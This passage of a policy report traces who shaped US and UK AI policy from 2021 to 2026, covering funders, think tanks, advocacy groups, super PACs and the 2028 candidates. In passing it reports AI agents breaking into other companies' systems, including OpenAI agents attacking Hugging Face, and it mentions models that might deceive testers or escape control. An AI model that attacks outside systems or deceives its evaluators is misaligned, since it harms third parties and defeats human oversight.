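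The commission's people may have mattered more than its report. One commissioner, Jason Matheny, had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. In early 2021 he took a senior White House post on technology and national security. Two of his Georgetown colleagues, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, also joined the administration.

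These specialists had studied AI for years before most politicians took notice, and some of them were working in government when the subject became urgent. In October 2022 the administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China, a policy the Georgetown centre had published detailed research on. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed his executive order on AI, which used emergency powers to make developers of the next generation of models report their safety tests to the government. By then Buchanan was the White House's special adviser on AI.

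Biden had promised neither measure in the 2020 campaign. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the alarm that followed would have pushed almost any president to do something. The specialists' influence therefore explains what the order contained better than it explains why Biden issued one. Without them, for example, a president might not have thought to tie the reporting duty to the amount of computing power used in training.

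### Fellows on a foundation's money

Open Philanthropy also paid for people in more junior jobs. Seventeen days before Biden signed the order, Bordelon (2023) reported in the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that the foundation was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, then about a year old, ran the fellowship. It trains people with technical expertise and helps them find placements of one or two years, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

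Bordelon charged that the network was pushing policymakers to focus on an AI apocalypse, potentially crowding out other worries, and that this could benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network. Open Philanthropy had backed OpenAI early on, and strict rules on advanced models might suit firms that could afford to comply. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story for Fortune, called the influence covert. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) objected that many of the people involved held several roles at once. It also pointed to RAND, a large think tank that advises the government, which Matheny was by then running. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study AI risk and $10 million in May for work on biosecurity.

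Conservatives later attacked the same network for different reasons. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* stresses Horizon's $2.9 million in seed money from Open Philanthropy and its links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors fund much AI safety work. *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the conservative group Bull Moose Project, claims that a wider circle of donors centred on Open Philanthropy's main funder has sent 99.8 per cent of its political giving to Democrats, by the group's own calculation. Critics have accused the fellows' funders of serving the AI companies and of serving the Democratic Party. Both accusations rest mostly on who funded the fellows, which is weak evidence of what any fellow did in a government office.

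Horizon justifies the programme by arguing that Congress was slow to understand social media and the gig economy and will struggle again unless it has staff who know the technology. Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon is a separate organisation that designs and manages its own fellowship. Outside money for congressional staff is also not new. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies helped pay for another group of AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

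These replies address the suggestion that the foundation gives fellows orders, but donors can also influence which dangers Congress has staff to explain. A donor who pays for AI and biotechnology specialists, but not for experts on workplace surveillance, has this influence even if every fellow is fair. The same is true of companies that fund fellows, and the best protection in both cases is probably for the office to say publicly who pays its staff.

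### The promise to repeal Biden's order

Trump began promising to cancel the order soon after Biden signed it, according to Fortune (2024). The Republican Party (2024) included the promise in its 8 July platform, calling the order "dangerous" and offering in its place AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Fortune noted that AI was not yet a top concern for voters, so the party did not need a popular position on it. The pledge appealed to a smaller audience of investors and founders, some of whom had ties to Trump's running mate, JD Vance.

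In *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute partly blames Biden, arguing that the order's sweeping use of presidential power made AI a partisan issue and "derailed the bipartisan momentum" for a law. But it is unclear whether Congress would have passed one, since the bipartisan group of senators working on AI in 2024 produced a list of priorities and no bill.

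Some of Trump's allies had gone further than the platform and drafted a replacement executive order. The Washington Post obtained the draft in July 2024. In a section titled "Make America First in AI", it called for "Manhattan Projects" for military technology, an immediate review of burdensome regulations, and industry-led agencies to evaluate models and protect them from foreign adversaries. According to ITPro Today, the people involved included employees of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded after he lost in 2020. CCStartup reports that the institute said the draft was not its official position and that it did not coordinate with any candidate or campaign. The claim of involvement comes from one unnamed person, but the institute clearly had access, since its chair, Linda McMahon, went on to co-lead Trump's transition.

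Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 and signed his own three days later. The new order repeated the platform's phrase about human flourishing (Fortune, 2025). Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that favours AI safeguards, called the order a "placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy. He said agencies had already frozen work begun under Biden.

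Within a week, Trump ordered the deregulation that the draft proposed, although he had promised most of it before the draft was written. In November 2025 he launched the Genesis Mission, a programme of AI for science, and compared it with the Manhattan Project. The draft's most original idea, industry-led evaluators, had no counterpart in his first orders. The closest match came in September 2026, when Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal and external auditors. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he has encouraged "self-policing". AI agents had broken into other companies' systems before the accord was signed, and this is a likelier reason for it than the draft, which was two years old by then.

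### Four safety proposals and the AI Action Plan

Trump's January order gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. On 6 February 2025 the White House asked the public to submit ideas by 15 March, and it received more than 10,000 responses. Anyone who had written a transition memo could resubmit it, and every large AI company could respond too.

Three of the groups that had prepared advice for the next president wanted different things. The Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, recruits specialists to write short memos that an agency could act on. Schmidt set up the Special Competitive Studies Project in 2021 to continue his commission's work. Its memos to the president dealt mostly with beating China in AI and with the energy and chips this would take. The Center for AI Policy, which brought university teams to Congress for a demonstration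 in February 2025, wanted binding rules. In April 2024 it had published a model bill that would require a federal permit for the most dangerous systems and let officials stop an AI project in an emergency.

While preparing the plan, the administration also decided the future of the AI Safety Institute, a small body that Biden's Commerce Department had created to test models under voluntary agreements with developers. In February, Vance told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future, and staff feared that the institute would close. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It remained the companies' main contact for testing and was told to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

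The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. Four safety proposals fared as follows.

| Proposal | Who had argued for it | In the Action Plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A federal permit for the most dangerous models, with power to stop them | Center for AI Policy | No. The plan promises fewer rules |
| A federal centre that tests frontier models for security risks | Federation of American Scientists, Anthropic and others | Yes, through the renamed institute and in partnership with developers |
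| An early-warning system through which developers report dangerous new abilities | Federation of American Scientists | Partly. Agencies are to prepare for AI incidents and encourage companies to share information |
| Research on how models reach their outputs | Federation of American Scientists and others | Yes, as a programme led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA |

Safety advocates got three proposals into the plan, wholly or in part, which is a good count for a year in which the vice president had mocked their cause. But none of the three imposes a new duty on AI companies. The clearest example is the early-warning proposal, which was meant to let the government learn of a dangerous ability before criminals did. A developer that finds such an ability shortly before a profitable release has a strong reason to keep quiet, and the plan only has agencies encourage sharing.

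The memos deserve little credit for the successes either. Anthropic had asked for government testing in its own submission, and in April 2025 its chief executive published an essay on the need to understand models' inner workings. Dean Ball, one of the plan's main drafters, had joined the White House science office that spring. He was a well-known opponent of California's first big AI safety bill, but he already knew safety researchers' ideas because he had argued with them in public for more than a year. The most hopeful reading for the memo writers is that a sceptic who understood their proposals kept the ones compatible with his president's policy. Many of the Special Competitive Studies Project's themes also appear in the plan, but Trump would have wanted to beat China without its help.

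The Center for AI Policy, whose proposal for a permit system had been rejected, ran short of money and wound down in 2025. Such a system looked hopeless that July, but its prospects improved after a year of AI hacking incidents. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by 4 December 2026, Congress had before it three serious proposals for a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

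### A vice president reads a forecast

*AI 2027* reached the top of the administration without a meeting or a memo. A small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story about companies that automate their own research and build superintelligence. In one ending the machines kill nearly everyone, and in the other the leading American company slows down in time. Ross Douthat, a columnist at The New York Times, interviewed Kokotajlo for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, published on 15 May 2025.

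Days later, Douthat recorded *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025) in Rome. When they discussed AI, Vance said he had read the paper by Douthat's recent guest. Douthat asked whether the government could bring about a pause if AI began to get out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might continue while the United States stopped.

Safety advocates have disagreed about whether this was a success. Some think the authors failed, since they wanted officials to consider a slowdown and Vance went straight to the race with China. Others find it remarkable that a sitting vice president treated a pause as an open question, given that competition with China had shaped Washington's view of new technology for a decade. The second group has the better argument about whether the authors got his attention, since Vance had dismissed this kind of worry in Paris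 three months earlier. However, anyone would answer differently in a prepared speech to foreign governments than in a long talk with a friendly columnist.

Nothing in the Action Plan two months later suggests that the forecast changed policy. Vance had raised the objection that most needed an answer, and a reader can't get a reply from an article. In a briefing, Kokotajlo could have asked him what evidence about China would change his mind, or described how two governments might check that both had stopped. But it is far from certain that Vance would have given him an hour.

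### Labour's promise

British safety researchers had unusually good access under Rishi Sunak. In May 2023 he met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street, and the government acknowledged that they had discussed existential threats. The next month he chose Ian Hogarth to lead a £100 million taskforce. Hogarth, an investor, had just published an essay urging companies to slow the race to "God-like AI". He brought in safety researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano as advisers. In November, Sunak held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into a permanent institute. He accepted the warning and funded research into it, but said Britain would not rush to regulate.

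In opposition, Labour promised the AI law that Sunak had put off. Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, said the party would put voluntary codes into law and require frontier developers to release their safety data, according to PoliticsHome. The party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

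Labour's pledge to regulate AI weakened within two weeks of the election. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's planned laws, ministers said only that they would seek to establish appropriate legislation. In *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*, Coulter counted more than 35 bills in the programme, none of them on AI models. An expert quoted by GZERO Media expected Keir Starmer to care less than Sunak about existential risk and more about nearer harms such as bias. In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and The Guardian reported that they had delayed the bill to stay in step with Trump's administration. The King's Speech of 2026 still included no AI bill.

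Advocates tried again after Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie conceded that the case for the promise in 2024 had relied on hypothetical future AI abilities, but argued that those abilities now existed. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that there had been no progress on a bill by September and that ministers had also rejected a legal "kill switch" for AI.

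The closest they have come to the promise is an amendment on AI to a different bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government tabled it on 19 October, with details to follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explains that the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. A developer would be treated as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company relies on its model. The powers would presumably not cover a dangerous model that no essential service uses.

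Smith objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine such broad powers, and that Britain depends on American and Chinese models whose developers it could drive away. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, against 11 per cent in the European Union. Her point about scrutiny is strong. The 7 per cent figure is less persuasive evidence against a frontier AI law, because Britain had no such law when those delays occurred.

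The institute that Sunak founded has done well without legal powers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that it was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. The government gave the institute £120 million in its November budget package, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. But Anthropic could have refused access, and in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs from three parties warned on 18 November that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models or disclosure of incidents. Their list of ten gaps in British law includes the lack of any power to halt a dangerous model, and covers most of what Labour promised in 2024.

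Burnham changed his tone at the end of the month. A cyberattack forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline, and the AI Security Institute's directors sent him the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). On 30 November he told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". His office had already announced that he would warn of "huge risks" from frontier models and would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to discuss them (Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026)). The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes one commentator who credits both the attack and the letter with making him take AI seriously. The two came too close together to separate their effects. Henry de Zoete, who co-wrote the letter, had been Sunak's AI adviser in 2023. He could warn a third prime minister because he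 was working inside the government when the attack came.

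## Who is trying to shape the AI policies of the 2028 presidential candidates?

In August 2026 Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run for president whether they supported Senator Bernie Sanders's call for the heads of AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". Only one answered directly, and none would go as far as Sanders, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). The question was awkward because agreeing would commit a candidate to halting a huge industry, while disagreeing might sound like support for uncontrollable machines. But some Democratic strategists feared that the party would enter the 2028 race with nothing to say about AI. Advocacy groups, former officials, unions and investors are now competing to shape the candidates' AI policies.

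### Where the hopefuls stand

Many of these Democrats took positions on AI within weeks of the warnings from AI researchers and executives in September. Mills and Curi reported in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (2026) that by late October the party was turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry. The positions below come from *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026), NBC Palm Springs' *Democrats Begin Shaping AI Policies Ahead of 2028 Presidential Race* (2026) and Boston 25 News.

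| Politician | Position by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Gavin Newsom, governor of California | Wants Congress to adopt California's rules or treat them as a minimum |
| Josh Shapiro, governor of Pennsylvania | Wants federal rules with independent oversight. Says a responsible policy could mean slowing advanced AI until its safety is clear |
| Pete Buttigieg, former transportation secretary | Wants federal regulation like that of nuclear power or aviation, and a "kill switch" for rogue AI |
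| Senator Jon Ossoff | Wants inspectors in AI laboratories, defences against bioterrorism and an international treaty |
| Senator Chris Murphy | Wants regulation that lets research continue safely |
| Senator Mark Kelly | Wants leading AI companies to pay for retraining and better unemployment benefits |
| Senator Ruben Gallego | Wants public jobs for workers who lose theirs to AI, with a tax on technology companies to pay for them |
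| Representative Ro Khanna | Wants a federal agency and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models. Co-sponsors Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence |
| Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Wants strict safety standards and public oversight. Co-sponsors the same bill |

Khanna and Ocasio-Cortez have come closest to answering yes to Axios' question. But Ocasio-Cortez also told her supporters that "the biggest threat to humanity are the tech oligarchs themselves", so her support for the ban doesn't mean she fears losing control of AI. Kelly's and Gallego's plans deal with job losses, which could happen even if every AI system worked as intended.

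A California advisory committee has recommended letting state officials limit the development of AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Newsom may have to defend this power, which is stronger than any he has proposed to Congress. He also has to consider Silicon Valley's money and influence, and for years he tried to balance regulation against the industry's growth.

Concerns about data centres have changed politicians' positions faster than arguments about extinction have. Shapiro took a harder line on new data centres as opposition grew in Pennsylvania. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on election day, 42 per cent of registered voters said limits on data centre construction were very important or their most important issue, according to Stokel-Walker in *Where the candidates stand on AI* (2026).

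### The groups courting Democrats

Alex Bores, a New York assembly member and former Palantir engineer, launched a non-profit called Who Decides on 15 September 2026. He had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that makes major AI developers disclose their safety protocols, and had lost a primary for Congress in June. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he and his former chief of staff, Anna Myers, had raised $10 million and wanted another $20 million in 2027. They plan to work in 11 battleground states through organisations already active there. Bores needed a coalition of 55 organisations to pass the RAISE Act. He now wants the AI groups that Democrats already trust to agree on a minimum programme while each develops its own.

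He is hurrying because voters already have firm views on a subject like Medicare, whereas on AI "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs". He says that 80 per cent of Americans want more AI regulation, but Gioino points to an Annenberg survey in which 65 per cent said the government had done too little, including 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans. The lower figure still reflects a majority in both parties and is safer for a candidate to use in a debate.

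Tomorrow Together, founded by Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, a deputy manager of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, concentrates on how Democrats talk about AI. The group spent $6.5 million in the midterms on candidates who wanted more regulation, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). On 13 November, as Democrats met in Denver to plan for 2028, it announced a research effort that will initially cost $1.1 million. Maddie Kriger, its chief program officer, thinks more and worse AI incidents are possible in the next year and wants to be ready to respond. Preparing early is sensible, but a campaign that receives only well-tested language will still need someone to draft the policy itself.

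The Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP) works on the economy. The people behind it include the pollster David Shor, the political strategist Morris Katz and Stef Feldman, a veteran of the Obama and Biden administrations. Its intended audience is Washington's policy elite, particularly liberals, according to *Announcing the Center for Shared AI Prosperity*. The announcement discusses taxing the leading AI companies or taking public stakes in them. Its author would prefer a safety net for people in every country but thinks American politics makes that very unlikely. City Journal's *AI Policy Should Focus on Diffusion, Not Redistribution* objects that the group's proposals could slow the gains it wants to share. Shor also spoke in Denver, where he said AI is a rare issue on which voters in both parties want regulation. Several of these groups may therefore be relying on Shor's reading of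 the electorate.

Two other groups come from the party's centre. One is the American Innovation Policy Forum, which Alex Roark, who worked at the Federal Communications Commission under Biden, founded to define a centre-left position on AI before 2028. According to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026), the forum would first hold listening sessions around the country. Its fellows would then turn what they heard into recommendations and brief lawmakers from the autumn, with advice from a council of former senior officials. As an example of a failure to listen, Roark cited a huge data centre that developers proposed in Utah while the governor was asking residents to save water. Public meetings can easily pick up local anger of this kind, but few people will attend to complain that a model might deceive its testers, so the method could leave out catastrophic risk unless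 the council adds it.

Third Way, a centrist think tank, has announced a $15 million campaign against the Democratic Party's left. According to Axios' *The Democratic establishment's ideas deficit* (2026), more than 100 people are working on a menu of policies that Third Way hopes 2028 candidates will choose from. The menu is meant to win back working-class voters, so AI will have to compete with wages and housing for a place on it.

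Unions can offer candidates votes as well as ideas. At the June convention of the AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions, leaders asked politicians for significant AI regulation. But they also want union members to build data centres (Axios, *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*, 2026), so a candidate who promises to stop construction could annoy those leaders.

House Democrats have a Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up in December 2025. Its members are Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee, Josh Gottheimer, Frank Pallone and Zoe Lofgren. Jeffries says it will give Congress an "aggressive framework" to act on, according to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*. A presidential candidate without an AI plan could adopt the party's, although the commission was not set up to advise candidates.

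The investor Ron Conway is trying to repair relations between the AI industry and the Democrats. In September he launched Project Blueprint, which has hired Jay Carney, who was Obama's press secretary and later an Amazon executive. Unlike most safety researchers, Carney knows many of the people who will run Democratic campaigns.

### The Republican contest

It isn't publicly clear who advises Vice President JD Vance, Secretary of State Marco Rubio or Governor Ron DeSantis on AI with 2028 in mind. Vance and Rubio have government staff and work for President Trump, who opposes most AI regulation. If either runs, he will have to defend Trump's record or explain why he is departing from it, so anyone who changes Trump's policy also changes the position both men would start from.

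Vance fears that heavy regulation would help China and protect big AI companies from smaller rivals. When AI executives asked for government oversight in September, he said it felt like a "Trojan horse". Stokel-Walker calls his attitude remarkably consistent, although in May 2025 Vance treated a pause in AI development as an open question. Experts usually open a briefing by listing company heads who have warned of extinction, but this could persuade Vance, who distrusts the companies, that they are behind the request. An expert might do better to show him how a rule would restrain OpenAI but leave a start-up alone.

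DeSantis has moved furthest from Trump on AI. He supports a "Citizen Bill of Rights for AI" that would protect users' privacy and restrict data centres, according to Common Dreams' *What Oligarchy Looks Like* (2026). These proposals have little to do with catastrophic risk, but because he is already willing to antagonise the industry, he may listen to other reasons to regulate it.

The America First Policy Institute, whose chair co-led Trump's last transition, launched an AI team in October 2025. The institute's *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025) names Yusuf Mahmood as policy director and Dean Ball, a main drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan, as a visiting fellow. The team says it wants American leadership in AI, transparency, and protection for families. Former Representative Chris Stewart, who chairs the team, also co-founded Public First Action, a group that campaigns for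 AI safeguards with money from Anthropic. Safety advocates therefore have a senior ally at one of the think tanks closest to Trump, though the institute may not share all of Stewart's views.

Some conservatives want stricter AI rules because they worry about children, religion and work. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies argued in November 2025 that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because David Sacks, then Trump's main adviser on the subject, represented Big Tech. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) quotes Toscano asking Trump to hear from religious Americans, workers and child safety advocates. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley objected when Republican leaders tried to use a defence bill to override state AI laws, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A Republican candidate could support stricter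 rules for these reasons without accepting any forecast about superintelligence.

On the other side, Taylor Budowich, Trump's former deputy chief of staff, leads the Innovation Council, whose donors are unknown. He planned to spend $100 million in the midterms promoting the president's AI agenda, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). According to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*, the group was meant to placate Trump's allies, who resented the AI industry for also spending on people outside his camp. Sacks endorsed the group soon after leaving his White House post.

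Popular Information also found web pages, later taken offline, on which the Innovation Council described worries about AI safety, job losses and data centres' energy use as "hoaxes". Trump called fears about AI a hoax that September. He may have got the word from allies like Budowich, but he has used it for so many other things that he could easily have chosen it himself.

### Who has actually met a candidate?

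Public announcements cover planned briefings in much more detail than completed ones. The firmest reports of private contact with possible candidates mostly involve companies. For example, Wes Moore talked with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Newsom reportedly met with lobbyists in Phoenix.

Bores told Fortune that he had been in touch with "the seven major presidential candidates" since his primary, and with 16 members of Congress in one week in September. He said everyone who had contacted him was a Democrat. He did not name the seven candidates, and "in touch" could mean anything from a text message to a long discussion. His account is still the strongest sign that an advocate of AI regulation has reached most of the Democratic field.

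Congress, where several hopefuls work, has also received briefings. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics and has warned that AI could escape human control, spoke privately to members of Congress in September 2026. Sanders was also holding briefings on AI's dangers that month, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. Kelly, Ossoff, Murphy, Gallego, Khanna and Ocasio-Cortez could all have attended a session for members, but saying that any of them heard Hinton would be a guess.

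Companies had access to Congress too. In July, days after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Sam Altman held closed-door meetings on Capitol Hill and at the White House, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams.

ControlAI continues to press for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human supervision. Its director, Connor Leahy, says interest in Congress has risen sharply in recent months, according to Fakti's *Democrats prepare an artificial intelligence plan*. He is describing the success of his own campaign, so the bills members introduce will be a better measure of their interest.

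Public First Action instead asks candidates in public where they stand. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the group wants AI to become a standard campaign subject. A questionnaire produces a promise that voters can check, but it doesn't let a politician think aloud as a private briefing does, and it can make a candidate commit to something before understanding it. Public First Action also has ties to super PACs with millions of dollars to spend.

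### The money and the Manhattan primary

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, wants one set of federal rules to replace state AI laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* compares its finances with those of Public First Action, and Futurism's *Groups Set Up to Shill AI and Data Centers* gives a figure for Meta's group.

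| Group | Known backers | Money | What it wants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Brockman, Andreessen, Horowitz, Lonsdale, Conway | $125 million raised | Federal rules that override state laws |
| Innovation Council | Undisclosed | $100 million planned | Support for Trump's AI agenda |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, for about half | $80 million raised | More oversight, and no override of state laws without federal safeguards |
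| American Technology Excellence Project | Meta | $65 million planned | State politicians friendly to the industry |
| Tomorrow Together | Not named | $6.5 million spent | More regulation |

These figures date from before the election or just after it, and they mix money raised, planned and spent, so they are not final midterm totals. Taken at face value, they show about $290 million for the three groups closest to the industry's or Trump's position, more than three times the total for the two groups that favour regulation. Leading the Future also has a non-profit offshoot, Build American AI, which runs advertisements on legislation and does not have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

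Bores was Leading the Future's first target. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, he writes that the super PAC promised to spend at least $10 million to keep him out of Congress and said publicly that it wanted to make an example of him. Think Big, its arm for Democratic races, eventually spent more than $8 million. Some of Think Big's ads attacked his work at Palantir, which one of Leading the Future's backers had co-founded. An affiliate of Public First Action spent money to support Bores. Outside groups spent more than $40 million on the race in total, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Bores lost on 23 June.

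The evidence that the AI industry beat Bores is mixed, and he might have lost by more without the super PAC Think Big's advertisements. Think Big accounted for roughly a fifth of the outside money. Weigel writes that Bores was nowhere near the front of the field when the super PAC picked him as a target. Shortly before the vote, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) judged that the advertisements had mainly made him better known in a crowded field.

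The threat of industry spending may have influenced candidates more than the spending itself. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, cites a Financial Times report that party strategists had told midterm candidates not to antagonise the industry's groups. Alex Jacquez, a former White House adviser, said few campaigns wanted to risk $20 million of hostile spending when they could stay silent. Presidential candidates have less reason to worry, because $20 million can overwhelm a House primary but would be a small part of the spending in a national race.

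By the autumn the threat had weakened somewhat. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, which campaigns for limits on money in politics, told The New Republic that Leading the Future had spent early to scare politicians, as the cryptocurrency industry had done in 2024, but had then almost stopped spending. Sledge (2026) also reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that a backlash in both parties made the AI super PACs change tactics.

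Voters who saw the advertisements often learned little about AI policy. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another advertisement promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Even if voters don't know what the donors want, a politician who wins with this kind of help does.

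The Democrats' debate rule on super PAC advertising will make the method harder to use in their presidential primary, though the rule may not cover attacks on a rival. Donors who can't safely buy advertisements for their favourite candidate may give more money to policy groups instead.

### Whose interest does the advice serve?

AI companies and their investors would gain or lose a great deal from the rules they recommend. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. It argues that a very small set of people is trying to decide how the government will regulate them. The total includes money from OpenAI's president and from Anthropic, although they funded opposite sides of a Manhattan race.

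The House Democratic commission has faced the same charge since it began. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) reports that advocacy groups complained to Jeffries in January 2026 that the commission's leaders had deep ties to Big Tech. Truthout later reported that Conway and his wife had given $58,000 to Lofgren's campaign and fundraising committee. Leading the Future endorsed Gottheimer, and Public First Action spent money to support Foushee. Jeffries replied to the wider criticism by promising strong proposals, which doesn't answer the complaint about donors. But membership of the commission has not kept Lieu from proposing rules the industry might dislike, as he helped introduce the bill to let regulators shut down dangerous AI systems.

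Leading the Future describes its purpose as a "positive, forward-looking agenda" for innovation. Its defenders can reasonably argue that fifty sets of state rules would burden any company. But OpenAI's record makes it hard to take the industry's stated views at face value. Altman asked the Senate for regulation in 2023 and told it in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". In September 2026, when OpenAI claimed to have supported several safety bills, Bores accused it of lobbying against them.

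Anthropic's position is more complicated because it funds campaigns to regulate companies like itself. Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, a spokesman for Public First Action, says the group exists to stop "a few billionaires" from deciding the future of AI. Critics such as Vance suspect big companies want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The RAISE Act doesn't fit this suspicion well, since it applies only to major developers. Anthropic could still benefit in other ways, for instance if a law slowed OpenAI down or made investors trust Anthropic more. According to Michigan Public, both companies planned to sell shares to the public in 2026.

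McGlynn would rather none of these super PACs existed, but while they do, he prefers that some of the money support regulation. That is a reasonable view for someone who already wants regulation, but it gives an undecided candidate no reason to trust Anthropic's advice. The candidate could ask whether a proposal would burden its sponsor, and whether experts with no stake in the company also support it.

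Campaigns should ask non-profits the same questions. Many donors to Bores's campaign worked in the AI industry, and he now offers to help Democrats agree on how to regulate it. Before accepting his help, a campaign should ask him who gave the non-profit Who Decides its first $10 million.

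## Does briefing change what politicians believe or do?

A briefing can succeed in five ways. The politician may agree to a meeting (access), read what the expert sends (attention), think differently about the danger (belief), commit to a position openly (public statement) or change what the government does (enacted policy). Any of these can happen without the next. A governor can meet an expert and ignore the advice. He can also sign a letter about a risk he privately doubts. ControlAI's tally of parliamentarians who signed its statement counts public statements, and nobody knows how many would have signed without a meeting.

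Experiments can deal with this problem. Researchers randomly choose which politicians receive a message and compare them with the rest, so the two groups differ only by the message and chance. Political scientists and economists have run such experiments on all five outcomes, though mostly on subjects much less disputed than AI.

### Emails about AI to 7,300 offices

The experiment closest to an AI briefing took place in late 2021 and measured legislators' attention. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. They randomly assigned each office one of six versions. Some told a story, such as Robert Williams's wrongful arrest because of facial recognition, while others gave neutral information with a fact sheet. The control emails only introduced the think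 tank and linked to its website. The emails also emphasised either technological competition or ethics, and invited the office to a webinar for legislators that December.

Schiff and Schiff counted clicks on the links, registrations for the webinar and attendance. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control emails and stories raised it by 34 per cent, a gap too small to show that stories work better. Their later article, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), puts the increase from stories at 30 per cent. All these figures are relative increases. If 50 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, a 34 per cent increase would mean that 67 responded to a story. Some of the increase may have come from linking to something more interesting than a think tank's home page.

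Legislators in both parties responded to ethical arguments as readily as to economic ones. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed AI laws. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures with the least access to information are therefore harder to reach by email.

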